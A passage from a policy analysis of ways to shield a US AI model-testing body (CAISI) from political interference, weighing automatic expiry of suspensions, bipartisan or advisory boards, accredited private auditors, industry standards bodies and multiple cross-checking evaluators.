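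The states tried several versions of this after 2020. Ohio's law lets legislators cancel an order by a resolution that the governor can't veto. A federal law could not do the same, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions in that way. Congress could pass an ordinary bill to end a suspension, but the president could veto it, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses. A federal law based on Kentucky's approach, in which restrictions end automatically unless legislators extend them, would avoid this problem.

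Automatic expiry carries two risks. If Congress were in recess or deadlocked on day 30, a dangerous model would return to use because nobody had voted. A president might also let one suspension expire and issue another the next morning, as Governor Whitmer did with Michigan's emergency. To prevent this, Ohio's 60-day ban on declaring a similar emergency is worth copying, with an exception for new evidence that the testers have published.

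Both House texts would end the testing centre's mandate after three or five years. This is a strange place for a time limit, because the centre cannot restrict anyone, while the export law that Lutnick used has no expiry date. A deadline makes Congress review the centre's work, but it also lets opponents close the centre by doing nothing.

### Leaders and advisers from both parties

Congress often gives commissions members from both parties. It can also require a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough that at least one member of the minority party must agree. The Congressional Research Service lists these among the options still open after *Slaughter*, but warns that they can slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

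A bipartisan board might have made it harder to present CAISI as an arm of the Biden administration in 2025, or of the Trump administration since. But a president can undo that balance. The law allowed no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party, but Trump removed both Democrats. If a board also needed a quorum, a president could stop it from acting by dismissing members and not replacing them. The CDC's vaccine advice stopped in 2026 because too few members of ACIP could vote.

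An advisory board would be less fragile because it would have no power over the tests, so an empty seat would not delay the work. Congressional leaders of each party could choose half of the members, who would review what CAISI had withheld and report publicly on whether it had good reasons. There is little direct evidence that such boards preserve trust. Denmark and Australia had high approval when their parties agreed in 2020, but those agreements were between political leaders, and appointing people to a board cannot create that kind of agreement.

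### Evaluators outside government

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that if the *Slaughter* ruling lets presidents control federal agencies more tightly, private auditors should do the testing under federal supervision. A clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones.

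CAISI and UK AISI also test models, so the federation overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests and on vendors they choose. Still, neutral assignment of auditors is better than letting a company choose its own. It would also spread the work among several organizations, so dismissing one official would not stop it.

The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and its head could be dismissed about as easily as CAISI's. A president who disliked an auditor could press the clearinghouse to withdraw its accreditation. The federation compares its plan to the auditing of public companies, where a board under government oversight supervises the accountants. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the law protecting that board's members from removal. A voluntary scheme also has trouble using strict auditors, because the companies that most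 need them can leave.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. AI companies have the specialists and computing power that governments lack, and the body could keep working through a change of president. It would be much weaker against pressure from its own members, who would pay for it and could lose billions of dollars if it recommended delaying a model. Like the nuclear industry's inspection body, it would need a government regulator behind it, or it should at least have to let outsiders repeat its tests.

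Several evaluators could also check one another. CAISI, UK AISI and a private auditor might each test the same model, publish their results separately and explain any disagreement. If a government then silenced its own testers, the others could still publish what they found. CAISI and UK AISI have already assessed Kimi K3 together, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would allow CAISI to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in hostile countries.

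Having several evaluators does not guarantee independent results. Most specialists come from the same few companies and use similar methods, so they may all miss the same danger. Companies could also give the most lenient evaluator the earliest access. If evaluators disagree, people may choose which one to trust by party, as many Americans now do with the CDC's and the paediatricians' vaccine schedules. Publishing the tests would at least let other specialists see why the results differed.

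### Independence, control and influence

The people who can interfere with a testing body are often the people who need to act on its findings. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. Moving CAISI to Congress or out of government would protect it from the White House, but might leave it with even less influence the next time the White House has to decide quickly about a model. UK AISI has so far not had to choose between protection and influence, but this depends on ministers' goodwill.

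Elected officials have good reasons to want control over a testing body. They should be able to decide whether it examines biological weapons risks or chatbots for children first, and to dismiss a director who manages it badly. They also have to answer for any decision to take a model away from millions of people. None of this requires control over test findings. Requiring the body to publish its findings and fixing its standards in advance would protect those findings while leaving the other decisions to politicians. These safeguards are also more likely to survive in court than legal protection against dismissal.

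They also give a president who fears bad news a reason to prevent the test. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from American companies, which would make that harder. But participation would still be voluntary for the companies, and a White House that wanted no results could let them know it would not mind if they declined.
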